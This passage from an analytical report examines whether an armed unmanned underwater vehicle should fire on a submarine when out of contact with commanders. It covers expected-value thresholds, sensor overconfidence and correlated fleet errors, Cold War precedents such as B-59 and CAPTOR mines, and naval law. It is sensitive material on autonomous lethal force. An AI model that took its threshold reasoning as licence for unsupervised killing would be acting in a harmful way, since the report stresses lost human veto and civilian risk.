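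Delay also changes how sure the vehicle needs to be before it acts. Horvitz and Rutledge (2013), in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, describe Protos, a program that chose how long to analyse a medical emergency before recommending an action. As delay made treatment less useful, the probability required to justify treatment rose. Protos stopped analysing one urgent case after 20 seconds, but in a less urgent version it continued for 40 seconds, until the whole range of possible probabilities lay below the threshold for treatment.

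The same thing happens in the strait if a torpedo fired late is less likely to save the ship. If that chance halves, B halves too, and the threshold for attacking instead of holding rises from 0.91 to 0.95. If the chance falls to a tenth of its original value, the threshold rises to 0.99. It would therefore be a mistake to program the vehicle to accept weaker evidence as time runs out.

### Warning the ship and buying time

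As well as attacking or waiting, the vehicle can warn the ship immediately. Suppose the warning saves half of B whenever no torpedo from the vehicle arrives in time, but sending it subtracts 0.05B because it reveals the vehicle and may alarm the submarine's captain. With the other figures unchanged, the options compare as follows.

| Policy | Value at p = 0.90 | Value at p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack at once | −0.10B | 0.45B |
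| Hold without asking | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, and hold on silence | 0.38B | 0.40B |
| Ask, and fire on silence | 0.23B | 0.47B |
| Warn and ask, and hold on silence | 0.59B | 0.62B |
| Warn and ask, and fire on silence | 0.32B | 0.56B |

Warning the ship and holding fire if no commander replies is now the best policy at both probabilities, and it remains best until p reaches about 0.97. The warning gives the ship some protection even without a reply, so a shot from the vehicle adds less.

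At p = 0.90, warning is better than waiting silently only if its downside is less than about 0.26B. A coded message that only the ship understands might meet that condition, but a loud sonar pulse aimed at the submarine might not. In this model, delaying the strait order's warning until minute four has no benefit unless the warning could provoke the submarine or interfere with the reply.

Making noise might gain time if it made the captain pause. Scerri and colleagues found that gaining time helps most when the chance of a reply is neither very high nor very low. If a reply is almost certain, it will probably come soon anyway, and if it is very unlikely, the extra minutes will help little. Shadowing might help by letting the vehicle listen from another angle for as long as it can keep up.

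### Where the numbers become unreliable

All these results assume that p is accurate, and earlier evidence on sonar classification gives good reason to doubt that. If the software reports 0.95 but is right only 85% of the time, attacking is worth −0.65B instead of 0.45B. Software that reports complete certainty would never wait for an answer. For a similar reason, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that developers should not build AI systems on models that don't account for uncertainty.

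Repeated readings can make false certainty worse. Suppose a five-second sound clip is nine times as likely to trigger an alarm if the contact is an attacker than if it is not, and p, the probability that it is an attacker, starts at one in a thousand. If the software treats each clip as independent, six alarms in a row raise p to 0.998 in half a minute. But if all six come from the same quirk in the background noise, they provide only as much evidence as one alarm, and p should be about 0.009. *On the Sequential Test and Distributed Detection* (2026) identifies the same weakness in the standard statistical method for deciding when to stop collecting data, which is generally no longer the best method when the observations share errors.

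A navy could ask for a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. If the vehicle would wait at every value in the range, it doesn't matter which one is right. A range of 0.85 to 0.97, however, includes values that favour waiting and values that favour attacking. *Meaningful human command* (2023) argues that commanders also need to know how the probability is distributed within such a range. That would help an officer who had planned for the case, but somebody still has to estimate the distribution from very few recorded attacks.

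Putting B and C on one scale is also difficult. The harms include deaths, a possible war and damage to relations with neutral states, and people disagree about how to compare them. Sometimes they can agree on what to do without agreeing on an exact ratio. At p = 0.90, asking first is better than attacking for anyone who thinks a mistaken attack is more than about five times as harmful as a missed one. At p = 0.95, the threshold is about eleven times. Attacking was the better choice at 0.95 in the earlier example, where C was ten times B, but asking would be better if C were twelve times B.

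Some people would choose caution even when attacking has the higher expected value. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on aligning AI models with a written specification, includes a rule that a model should accept a somewhat worse expected outcome to reduce the risk of irreversible harm. At p = 0.95, asking first and holding fire if no reply comes gives up about 0.05B compared with attacking immediately, or about 15 lives if B is 300, but it removes a one-in-twenty chance of a mistaken attack. However, the rule rests partly on the idea that people can usually return to a missed opportunity. They could not do so in the strait, because the loss of the ship would be as final as the loss of the submarine.

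### The same mistake across a fleet

A mission order may govern many vehicles. Suppose 20 vehicles carry the same software, and each attacks a contact when p is 0.95. If their errors are independent, they will make one wrongful attack on average, and there is almost no chance that all 20 attacks will be wrongful. If one shared flaw causes every error, the average is still one, but there is a 5% chance that all 20 attacks will be wrongful. A software update or a new type of friendly submarine could expose such a flaw.

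The difference matters because 20 wrongful attacks could do far more than 20 times the harm of one. Governments might contain the fallout from one sinking by treating it as an accident, but they would struggle to explain 20. If the harm grew with the square of the number of wrongful attacks, the shared flaw would do about ten times as much harm on average as independent errors, and a threshold calculated for one vehicle doesn't account for that.

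Blocked communications make the problem worse, because headquarters may discover the flaw after the first attack and be unable to tell the other vehicles to stop. A navy could reduce the danger by using different classifiers on different vehicles or by updating a few vehicles at a time. It could also let only one or two vehicles leave port with permission to fire when out of contact. That limit would work without any communication, but an enemy who knew about it might try to exploit it.

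### Objections to weighing lives

Some people reject expected-value reasoning about killing. They believe that the crew of a submarine that is not about to attack have a right not to be killed, and that this right is no weaker when sinking the submarine would protect a ship with more people aboard. They may also think that killing someone is worse than failing to prevent a death, even when the number of deaths is the same.

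The disagreement is clearest if the ship carries 3,000 people instead of 300. B is then ten times larger and equals C, so the threshold for attacking instead of holding drops from 0.91 to 0.50, and the formula would permit an attack at even odds. Someone who believes in the crew's right would object that the extra passengers are not evidence of what the submarine is doing, so the vehicle should need evidence just as strong as before.

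A defender of expected value could make C much larger. That raises the threshold, but for any finite C the threshold still falls as the number of people on the ship grows. Requiring complete certainty would avoid this, but it would also forbid a human crew to defend itself, since no sonar officer is ever certain. People who believe in the crew's right therefore need a standard of evidence too, unless they reject all killing, but they can set it without considering how many people an attack might save.

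The two approaches can be combined by requiring a fixed standard of evidence before weighing harms. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) does something similar in an invented test case, where the rules of engagement allow an autonomous weapon to act only when it can distinguish targets from non-targets with high confidence. The researchers then rank situations by expected utility, weighing the protection of friendly forces against proportionality. They also suggest that a weapon could use simulations to derive those weights itself before deciding whether to fire. In the strait, that would let the software set the ratio of C to B, which largely determines whether it attacks.

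## How have crewed submarines and automatic weapons been governed when out of contact?

Long before they had UUVs, navies had to decide what a commander or weapon could be allowed to do when out of contact. Submarine captains have spent weeks out of touch with headquarters, and since the Second World War some torpedoes and mines have searched for targets after release. These precedents are relevant to the strait, but each relied on something an armed UUV may lack, such as a captain, a war already under way or being confined to a very small area.

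### The submarine B-59

On 1 October 1962, four Soviet diesel-electric submarines left the Kola Peninsula, in the Arctic, for Cuba. Each carried 22 torpedoes, one with a nuclear warhead. During the voyage, the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. On 27 October, American ships and aircraft trapped one of the submarines, B-59, whose batteries were almost flat. According to the National Security Archive (2022), a Washington group that publishes declassified documents, the Americans did not know how close its captain, Valentin Savitsky, came to using the nuclear torpedo.

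The submarines had poor contact with Moscow. The USSR Northern Fleet Headquarters (1962) reported in *About participation of submarines*, its account of the voyage, that American jamming delayed Moscow's orders by several hours to a full day. The crews pieced together the news from American public radio. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was aboard B-59. In a 1997 talk, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, he recalled that the crews knew the situation was tense but learned only after returning home that it had been on the verge of war.

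The Americans dropped practice depth charges, about as powerful as hand grenades, to signal that the submarine should surface. On 24 October, Washington had sent Moscow a notice explaining the signal. The captains later told interviewers that the notice never reached them, according to the National Security Archive (2012), but Peace News reports that B-59 received it before diving on 25 October. Knowing the signal might not have helped much, because Northern Fleet Headquarters wrote that nobody could tell such blasts from real depth bombs. The temperature inside the submarine was 45 to 50°C, carbon dioxide was building up, and men were fainting.

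Accounts of the captain's authority also differ. Arkhipov cited written instructions that allowed the use of conventional weapons on orders from the navy's commander-in-chief or if the submarine came under armed attack. Stricker, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, quotes Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, as saying that an admiral told the captains they could use the nuclear torpedo if an attack holed the hull below the waterline, if gunfire holed it above the waterline, or if Moscow gave the order. Burr and Blanton (2002), in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, describe a stricter rule on a third submarine, B-130, where the officer guarding the torpedo told the captain that arming it required permission from headquarters. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, notes that crews had custody of naval nuclear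 weapons and that the weapons did not yet have blocking devices, so no electronic lock enforced any of these rules.

| Witness | Where he was | What he described |
|---|---|---|
| Vadim Orlov, head of radio intercepts | Inside B-59 | While submerged, Savitsky ordered the nuclear torpedo readied, then calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and surfaced |
| Anatoly Leonenko, torpedo officer | Inside B-59 | Savitsky gave the order while submerged and again on the surface, where Arkhipov stopped him |
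| Ryurik Ketov, captain of B-4 | On another submarine | On the surface, Savitsky called for a dive and the nuclear torpedo, but Arkhipov called him back before the order reached the torpedo officer |
| Vasily Arkhipov | On the conning tower | Searchlights blinded Savitsky, who could not give any orders until he saw that the aircraft was firing past the submarine |

There is only weak evidence for the popular account that three officers had to agree before B-59 could fire and that Arkhipov alone refused. Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a review of Serhii Plokhy's history *Nuclear Folly*, notes that Plokhy does not confirm the vote. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, Orlov credits Savitsky with controlling his temper before consulting the others. Arkhipov never mentioned a role for himself, and he resented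 the press coverage. Burr and Blanton add that the other captains did not believe Savitsky would have ordered the torpedo readied. However, Plokhy draws on two other men aboard B-59, Leonenko and the navigator, who remembered that order. Savitsky probably did give it, but whether he would have gone on to fire is much less certain.

According to Leonenko, a message from the Americans ended the danger. An American aircraft had flown over with searchlights and guns firing, and Savitsky hurried below, thinking he was under attack. His signals officer, who was carrying a searchlight, got stuck in the hatch. Arkhipov, still on the bridge, saw the destroyer USS *Cony* flashing an apology for the aircraft and called off the preparations. B-59's crew could read a lamp a few hundred metres away even though they could not reach their own headquarters. A UUV that receives only its own navy's coded messages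 would have missed the apology. Designers could make it recognise an opponent's plain signals too, at least as a reason to delay a shot.

Whether a machine in Savitsky's place would have fired depends on which rule it was programmed to follow. Under the rule Ketov remembered, it would have held fire, because nothing in the accounts suggests that the Americans holed B-59's hull. Under the written rule about armed attack, it might well have launched a conventional torpedo, since the aircraft fired about 300 cannon rounds and explosions went off close by. Arkhipov said the decision depended on whether gunfire past the submarine counted as an armed attack, which a programmer would have had to settle months earlier.

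Another submarine, B-75, had orders closer to the running case of the vehicle in the strait. Burr and Blanton report that it left Russian waters at the end of September with two nuclear torpedoes and orders to protect Soviet transport ships, using any weapons if someone attacked them. B-75 was to respond to an attack, whereas the vehicle would have to predict one. Moscow recalled B-75 after President Kennedy announced the blockade, but the recall depended on the message getting through. Soviet leaders were more cautious about their forces in Cuba. In September 1962 the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, considered letting the commander there use tactical nuclear missiles against an invasion if he lost contact with Moscow. Malinovsky had the order written but declined to sign it.

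### Letters of last resort

Britain keeps one submarine with nuclear missiles on patrol at all times, and only the prime minister, or a deputy named in a crisis, can order a launch. An enemy might hope to prevent retaliation by killing everyone who can give that order and destroying the transmitters. According to Gower's *United Kingdom* (2019), each prime minister prepares for this soon after taking office by writing to the captain of each submarine, saying what to do after such a strike. Nobody else knows what the letters say. Forces News' *The mysterious instructions to Britain's Trident-armed subs in case of nuclear apocalypse* describes them as identical handwritten notes, each in a safe inside another safe.

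The Guardian reported in 2016 that the options in British prime ministers' letters to nuclear submarine captains were said to include retaliating, going to Australia, placing the submarine under American command, or using the captain's own judgment. Outsiders cannot check this against old letters. In July 2026 the Ministry of Defence told a journalist that it had no documents on the options and pointed to earlier answers that nobody keeps superseded letters, according to tompashby's *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains* (2026).

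The letters do delegate a decision about lethal force to someone the government may never be able to contact again. But lost contact alone does not put them into effect. Gower, a former submarine commander who later oversaw policy for the system, writes that the captain must first complete a long and complex series of checks to establish that Britain has suffered a devastating strike. The captain has time for these checks because retaliation does not have to happen within minutes. A nuclear attack on a whole country would also leave evidence on every radio band. By contrast, the vehicle in the strait has ten minutes and needs evidence of what one captain intends.

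The arrangement also limits how the missiles can be locked. Gower explains that British missiles have no electronic locks requiring an outside code, because a captain acting on the letter could not obtain one. A navy that wanted a UUV to be able to fire when out of contact would face the same choice. In the strait order, the torpedo stays locked until a signed permission arrives. If the order let the vehicle fire without a reply, the vehicle's own software would have to be able to release the weapon, and a software fault could then release it too.

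Podvig describes a Soviet reserve command post that could issue a launch order if the leadership had sent a preliminary authorisation, sensors had detected nuclear explosions, and both the leaders and the General Staff's main command post were gone. In the 1980s, officials discussed having the post launch automatically, without a human decision, once these conditions held. The idea did not win enough support, and the system never operated that way.

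### Command by negation

Under command by negation, a subordinate acts on a plan without waiting for approval, keeps the commander informed and stops if told to. The US Navy uses it to defend groups of ships against missiles and aircraft, because seeking approval for every action would take too long. Captains apply the same idea when they send a message that begins "unless otherwise directed" and states what they intend to do.

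Command by negation treats silence as consent, which makes sense only if the commander has received the plan and a veto could get back in time. On the worst link described earlier, 9% of packets arrived. A commander who sent "do not fire" every five seconds for a minute would have about a one-in-three chance of never getting through, even if packet losses were independent. With the link down, the altered version of step 5, in which the vehicle fires when no reply comes, would be delegated authority with no working veto, though it would look like command by negation to the people who wrote it.

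The method suits actions that a commander can correct later. For example, a vehicle could report that it will shadow a contact or move to another part of its assigned area unless someone objects. If the objection arrives an hour late, the vehicle can still turn back.

### What a captain adds to an order

The instruction "use your own judgment" works for a submarine captain because the prime minister can assume the captain knows what the war is about, which losses the country could bear and what earlier orders were meant to achieve. A programmer can put some of this knowledge into an unmanned vehicle's mission order, but only the parts that someone thought of beforehand.

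People can also doubt an order that passes every formal check. Podvig recounts a malfunction in the mid-1970s that sent an automatic alert order to about thirty Soviet missile command centres. Only one put its forces on alert, while the others recognised the order as a mistake. Podvig credits such restraint partly to officers' expectation that a nuclear war would follow a long crisis, and partly to their low opinion of their own equipment. Software can imitate this by starting with low estimates of the probability of war and the reliability of its sensors. It will still struggle to notice that a valid message makes no sense given current events, particularly if it has not received news of them. The same scepticism can lead an officer to ignore a genuine order.

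Fear of dying can also restrain a captain. Burr and Blanton repeat an account in which the captain of B-130 ordered his torpedoes prepared to impress the political officer, then told subordinates that he would not fire the nuclear one "because we would go up with it if we did." A UUV would not be restrained by that fear, but it would also not be driven by pride, as Savitsky may have been when he reportedly shouted that the crew would die rather than disgrace the navy. Heat and bad air would not affect its judgement in the same way. Given these advantages, a fair test would compare the vehicle with the whole range of captains, including exhausted ones, rather than with Arkhipov alone.

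Arkhipov's position mattered too. He held the same rank as Savitsky and a senior post in the brigade, so he could contradict the captain. He was also standing elsewhere and saw something Savitsky had not. A second program on a UUV would provide the same check only if it had different evidence from the first and could block the shot.

### Torpedoes that search after launch

Homing torpedoes have searched for targets on their own since 1943, when Germany and the United States brought acoustic models into service. A modern one usually travels a set distance before it switches on its seeker. It then weaves or circles, listening for noise or sending out sound pulses, and steers towards whatever matches its settings. If it loses the target, it searches again until its fuel or battery runs out. Many heavyweight torpedoes trail a wire that lets the crew redirect them, but the wire can break.

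Before firing, the crew chooses the target, the direction, the point where the search begins and the depths the torpedo may enter. In the strait, a depth limit could keep a torpedo that missed the submarine from rising to hit the friendly ship, provided the ship's hull stayed above the limit. The same setting would also protect a submarine at periscope depth. These limits restrict where the torpedo can do harm but do not help it recognise what it finds there.

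Some torpedoes have turned back on the submarine that fired them. In March 1944, USS *Tullibee* sank in the Pacific after one of its own torpedoes hit it, and only one crewman survived. That October, USS *Tang* fired its last torpedo at a Japanese ship in the Taiwan Strait. The torpedo curved round and struck *Tang* in the stern, killing 78 men. Both torpedoes were meant to follow a preset course rather than home in on a target, and their steering failed.

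A homing torpedo can turn back on the submarine that launched it even when it is working properly, because that submarine's propeller may be the nearest. German crews therefore had orders to dive and go quiet after firing acoustic torpedoes. Designers later added cut-offs that disable a torpedo if it turns too far towards its launch point, and minimum distances before the warhead arms. These safeguards don't require the torpedo to distinguish friend from enemy or communicate with anyone. A UUV's designers could use similar ones, such as a ban on firing towards a charted shipping lane. Such safeguards don't work if the instrument measuring the turn or the vehicle's position fails along with the system it is supposed to check.

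### CAPTOR and Hammerhead

The closest precedent for an unattended weapon that hunts submarines is the American Mk 60 CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo". It entered service in 1979 as a deep-water mine, which the US Navy hoped would block the routes Soviet submarines would take into the Atlantic in a war. Each mine held a Mk 46 lightweight torpedo instead of a simple explosive charge.

An aircraft, ship or submarine laid the mine, and an anchor held its capsule upright well below the surface. The mine used passive sonar to listen for machinery and propeller noise. It did not respond to sounds that appeared to come from surface ships, but if a sound seemed to come from a submarine, it switched to active sonar to measure the distance. Once the target was close enough, the capsule opened and released the torpedo, which searched with its own sonar and attacked. Published estimates put the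 mine's detection range at roughly a kilometre, though the torpedo could travel several times further.

People set the limits before the mine entered the water. Commanders decided whether to lay a field, and planners chose its position and depth. Technicians set how long the mine would stay active, after which it was supposed to make itself harmless. According to some descriptions, CAPTOR could recognise friendly submarines by their sound, but a navy would have been rash to rely on that. It was safer to tell its own captains where the mines lay.

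CAPTOR therefore automated the first two of the four judgments in step 2 of the strait order, detecting a contact and classifying it as a submarine. Planners mostly settled the other two, identity and intent, by deciding that any submarine passing that spot in wartime was a target. This supports the claim that navies have accepted weapons that sink crewed submarines without human approval for each attack. But it offers little support for firing in the strait, where no war has begun. The Navy also never used CAPTOR in combat before retiring it after the Cold War, so the precedent is untested.

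Hammerhead is its intended successor, another moored capsule, built around the newer Mk 54 torpedo. The US Navy planned to lay it with the Orca, its extra-large UUV. By 2025 the Navy had announced plans and prototype work but had not declared Hammerhead operational. The Orca would only deliver the mines, and might be back in port when one of them fired. An order forbidding the vehicle to attack would then do little good unless it also covered the mines. US policy on autonomous weapons exempts mines, so the vehicle and the mines could also come under different rules.

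### The anti-ship Tomahawk

In the 1980s the US Navy had a version of the Tomahawk cruise missile for sinking ships up to about 460 kilometres away. The crew that launched it could not see that far and had to rely on reports from aircraft, satellites or other vessels. The missile flew at roughly 480 knots, so a shot at full range took about half an hour. A ship travelling at 25 knots could cover about 24 kilometres in that time, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,800 square kilometres. The missile could fly a search pattern when it arrived and use its radar to find a ship, but the crew could not call it back.

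The radar could find a large ship more easily than it could tell a Soviet cruiser from a neutral freighter. Missiles had already hit the wrong ship in the Falklands War in May 1982, when Argentine aircraft fired two Exocets at British warships. The warships' decoys diverted the missiles, which then hit the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a merchant ship carrying supplies, and killed 12 men.

The Navy withdrew the anti-ship Tomahawk in the 1990s without having fired one in combat, and converted missiles to attack targets on land. It did so in large part because distant ships were hard to find and identify. The Soviet fleet, the missile's main target, had also largely stopped being a threat, so the decision does not show that the Navy objected in principle to a missile choosing among ships. When the Navy returned to the idea with the Maritime Strike Tomahawk, it added a better seeker and a data link that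 lets people redirect the missile in flight. A submerged UUV could have the better seeker, but it could not rely on the data link.

### How an armed UUV differs

Ritchey, an American submarine officer who won a naval essay prize in 2008, argued that torpedoes might already count as UUVs, though ones with short endurance and limited flexibility. In the essay, Ritchey described building a simple armed UUV by adding a booster for range and a basic communications package to a torpedo. Ritchey also warned against treating such vehicles exactly like crewed submarines, because they affect shipping more like moving mines. The comparisons to torpedoes and mines are helpful, but UUVs can have longer endurance than torpedoes and more mobility than mines, so a navy cannot count on the same limits.

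| Weapon | Time alone | Area it can search | What it may attack | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homing torpedo | Minutes | Near a target that the crew has chosen | Whatever fits its seeker and depth limits | Sometimes, by wire |
| CAPTOR | Months | A few square kilometres around a fixed point, before the torpedo's own search | Submarines | None, though a timer disarms it |
| Anti-ship Tomahawk | About half an hour | Hundreds or thousands of square kilometres | Large ships | None |
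| Armed UUV | Days to months | Its whole patrol box | Whatever its order and software allow | Only when a message gets through |

At three knots, the vehicle in the strait could travel almost 1,900 kilometres during its 14-day order. If it could hear a submarine a kilometre away on either side, it would sweep about 3,700 square kilometres, more than a thousand times the area of the circle around one CAPTOR. In a small patrol box it would cover much of the same water repeatedly, but it would still meet more contacts than a stationary mine, and each contact could cause a false alarm. A navy can tell neutral captains where a minefield is. To protect them equally from a UUV, the navy would have to announce the patrol box and keep the vehicle inside it.

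When a captain fires a torpedo, the information behind the decision is usually minutes old by the time the weapon strikes. The officers who approve a UUV's order may be relying on information about the political situation that will be two weeks old by the end of the patrol. For a CAPTOR mine, the information could be older still, which is one reason planners intended the weapon for war, when any hostile submarine would still be a target months later.

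A UUV could be easier to recall than a mine because it can come up at set times to listen for orders, whereas CAPTOR had only its timer. With expiring permissions like those in the strait order, a navy could arm the UUV for a few hours at a time during a war and keep its torpedo locked otherwise.

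## What does the law require before a vehicle uses force on its own?

No treaty deals specifically with armed UUVs, so lawyers apply the rules for ships, torpedoes and mines, along with the general law on when states may use force. In wartime, a navy may sink an enemy submarine simply because it belongs to the enemy's armed forces. In peacetime, it may do so only in self-defence, so it matters what the submarine's captain is about to do.

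Two manuals written by groups of experts collect the wartime rules, but neither binds any state. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers the San Remo Manual of 1994 the main reference for naval warfare. The ICRC's *The humanity compass* (2025) described an update as still under way in October 2025, so the 1994 text remained the latest edition. Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, a German professor of international law, recalls in the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* that some of the experts found the update too slow and too limited. They left to write *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare*, which the US Naval War College published in a second edition in 2025.

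### Warship, equipment, torpedo or mine

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship is a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces, carries its markings, is under the command of a commissioned officer and has a crew under military discipline. A UUV can meet some of these conditions easily. A navy can paint its flag on a UUV, and several governments already treat uncrewed craft as ships or vessels. Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues (2025), in *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*, report that Britain registered 23 uncrewed craft in 2021. In a 2002 case about an uncrewed submersible, a Canadian court ruled that a craft with no one aboard can be a vessel.

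The main dispute is whether a warship's crew must be aboard. *From technology to law*, a study of sea drones, argues that it must, and that a navy can therefore use an unmanned craft only as a weapon. Heintschel von Heinegg traces the definition of a warship back to 1856, when European states agreed to stop licensing private crews to capture ships. On this reading, the definition is meant to ensure that the people who fight at sea are under military discipline, and a crew ashore can meet that requirement. The Newport Manual and the US Navy's handbook for commanders both accept remote crews.

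Many others disagree. Heintschel von Heinegg reports considerable opposition among the experts updating the San Remo Manual, and SCSPI, a Chinese research group, objects in *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules* that Washington is making law by itself. Schmitt and Goddard (2016), in *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems*, think UUVs are unlikely to qualify as warships even if they are ships. Nasu and Letts (2020), in *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems*, point out that the drafters of the 1907 definition never considered unmanned craft, so their wording is weak evidence for either side. For now, other states can reject whatever classification a navy chooses.

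The classification matters because only warships have belligerent rights, which are the rights to attack, to stop and search merchant ships, and to enforce a blockade. When armed forces use a weapon, these rights belong to them and not to the weapon.

| Classification | Who may use it to attack in war | Peacetime rights in foreign territorial waters | Main difficulty for an armed UUV |
|---|---|---|---|
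| Warship | Its own officer and remote crew | Innocent passage, on the surface and showing its flag | No one is aboard |
| Part of a warship | The ship that launched it | Unclear when it operates far from that ship | The ship must keep sufficient control |
| Torpedo | The armed forces that fire it | None | It may be unclear when the vehicle has "missed" |
| Mine | The armed forces that lay it | None | A UUV moves around |

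A UUV's right to use force would be most limited if it were classed as a government ship that is not a warship. Nasu and Letts write that it could then use force only in self-defence, unless it was launched from a warship that kept enough control over it. A large UUV launched from a pier has no such parent ship, so a navy that could not get it accepted as a warship would probably call it a weapon.

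Nasu and Letts expect the distinction between a torpedo and a reusable vehicle to depend on what the designers intended. Ukraine's Sub Sea Baby, which explodes when it attacks, resembles a torpedo. The vehicle in the strait carries a torpedo and is meant to return, so it probably isn't a torpedo itself. The distinction between a UUV and a mine is less clear. The US Navy's Submarine Launched Mobile Mine travels to its position under its own power and then waits for a ship, much as a UUV might wait on the seabed. *The Unresolved Legal Status of Maritime Drones*, published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, recommends that states classify such craft case by case.

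Losing contact makes it harder to call a UUV a warship. In the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025), James Kraska, who helped write the manual, says the new edition clarifies that a vessel operating independently of human decision-making may still be under the command of an officer on another ship or ashore. *From technology to law* reaches the opposite conclusion about fully autonomous craft, because software cannot hold an officer's commission. Crewed submarines remain warships when headquarters cannot reach them, so it would be odd if a UUV stopped being one whenever noise in the water cut off contact. But a submarine's commanding officer is aboard, while the officer responsible for the vehicle in the strait cannot control it during the ten minutes.

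### The glider that China seized

On 15 December 2016, a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater glider in the South China Sea while a US survey ship, the USNS *Bowditch*, was recovering it and another glider. The Pentagon called the glider a sovereign immune vessel and demanded its return. China said its sailors had picked up an unidentified device to protect passing ships. It returned the glider five days after the seizure.

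Sovereign immunity protects a state's property from seizure by other states. Nasu and Letts conclude that China had no right to take the glider because it belonged to the US government, whatever its classification. A navy can therefore claim immunity for a UUV in peacetime without calling it a warship. *From technology to law* is more cautious. It argues that a craft classed as a weapon might have immunity because of its government service, but not because of its class. The incident is a limited precedent for a vehicle working alone, since the *Bowditch* was nearby and controlling the glider.

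Immunity gives less protection in other states' territorial waters, which can extend 12 nautical miles from the coast. A coastal state that regards an armed UUV as a weapon may treat its mere presence there as a violation of sovereignty. Nasu and Letts expect some states to seize the vehicle, or destroy it and claim self-defence. In wartime, immunity gives no protection from the enemy, who may capture or sink a military UUV.

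These rules also limit where a UUV can guard a strait. If the strait is less than 24 nautical miles wide, the territorial waters of the states on either side may cover all of it. Ships may still pass through an international strait, but they have to proceed without delay, which a vehicle patrolling there for 14 days does not do. The strait order confines the vehicle to a box outside territorial waters, and a narrow strait may have no room for one.

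### Choosing targets in wartime

Suppose the two states are now at war. The principle of distinction allows attacks only on military objectives, and an enemy submarine is a military objective whether or not it is about to fire. The vehicle therefore no longer has to infer the captain's intent.

This greatly affects how often an alarm would identify a lawful target. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that 20 of every 1,000 contacts are hostile submarines, and that one of those is about to attack. The software flags 95% of hostile submarines and 1% of everything else. In war, about two in three alarms would identify a lawful target. In peace, only about one in thirty would identify a submarine about to attack.

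Even in war, one alarm in three would be false. The law sets no percentage for how sure an attacker must be. The San Remo Manual requires the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack to do everything feasible to limit it to military objectives. Planners can do some of this before launch, but they cannot know what the vehicle will encounter.

| Rule | What planners can settle before launch | What remains at the moment of firing |
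|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Which kinds of vessel the vehicle may attack, and where | Whether this contact is one of them |
| Proportionality | How much civilian harm is too much | Which civilian ships are within the torpedo's reach |
| Precautions | The weapon, the area, the sensors and the time limits | Whether another check is possible |
| Surrender | Which signals must stop an attack | Whether the crew has given one |
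| Cancelling an attack | When permission expires | Whether something has changed |

Distinction is easier to apply to merchant ships. Even an enemy merchant ship is a civilian object unless it does something that makes it a target, such as resisting a search or sailing in a convoy with enemy warships. A UUV could hardly order a ship to stop or inspect its cargo. Nasu and Letts write that using UUVs to monitor lanes shared by civilian ships and enemy warships would be unlawful if the vehicles could not limit their attacks to military objectives. The simplest solution is to forbid a UUV, before it leaves port, from attacking anything at the surface. Few civilian craft travel submerged, so this limit would protect most of them.

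It would not help neutral submarines. Under the San Remo Manual, neutral warships may pass through, under and over straits bordered by states at war. The manual advises neutral governments to give notice of passage as a precaution. A headquarters could use that notice to keep a crewed submarine from attacking, but a UUV that had been out of contact for a week would not have it. The 1% error rate above is also too low for this case, because a neutral submarine sounds much more like a hostile one than a whale or a trawler does.

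The San Remo Manual also requires attackers to presume, when in doubt, that a normally protected surface ship is not helping the enemy's military action. The US Department of Defense rejected a general presumption of this kind in its law of war manual until it revised the text in 2023. An unidentified submarine is plainly military, so the San Remo presumption does not directly cover it. But a navy that fired whenever it was unsure of a submarine's nationality would still struggle to show that it had tried to distinguish enemies from neutrals.

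Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. According to Kraska, the second edition of the Newport Manual clarifies that this rule works differently at sea than on land. Nasu and Letts write that naval warfare is mainly about objects and platforms, not individuals. A submarine's crew are combatants, so their deaths do not count as civilian harm, but harm to civilians on a ferry that the torpedo hits by mistake does. Planners could remove the need for software to weigh these harms by forbidding a shot whenever any civilian ship is within the torpedo's reach, which is more than eight kilometres for a ten-minute run. The vehicle would still have to detect those ships. This restriction would be stricter than the law requires, and in a busy strait it might rule out most shots.

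Precautions are harder to specify in advance because the law ties them to what is feasible. For naval operations, the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. Asking an officer before firing is not feasible when the link is down, but the navy knew before launch that the link would probably fail. It could have sent a crewed submarine, stationed a relay nearby or kept the vehicle out of waters where neutrals pass. Lawyers assessing the attack would have to consider those earlier choices too.

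An attacker may not fire on a vessel that has surrendered. A submarine usually surrenders by surfacing, as the German U-570 did off Iceland in August 1941, when its crew showed a white flag to a British aircraft. Software may not recognise a flag, but a mission order can require the vehicle to hold fire at any contact that surfaces. This protects crews that surrender, but it also spares some that surface for other reasons. A submarine too damaged to surface might be able to send only an acoustic distress signal, which the vehicle would also have to recognise.

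The duty to cancel an attack is the hardest one for a vehicle out of contact to meet. Under the San Remo Manual, attackers must cancel or suspend an attack as soon as it becomes apparent that civilian harm would be excessive. The vehicle can watch for a ferry entering the area, but if only headquarters knows that the submarine is now carrying rescued civilians, or that the war ended an hour ago, the vehicle cannot find out and its commanders cannot stop the attack. Since commanders can foresee this, the duty gives them a strong reason to make permission to attack expire within hours instead of days.

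After an engagement, both sides must also take all possible measures to find survivors. *Naval robots and rescue* discusses how this duty applies to unmanned systems. A UUV cannot take anyone aboard, but it could release a buoy that reports the position, and its navy could write that into the mission order.

### Mines adrift and torpedoes that miss

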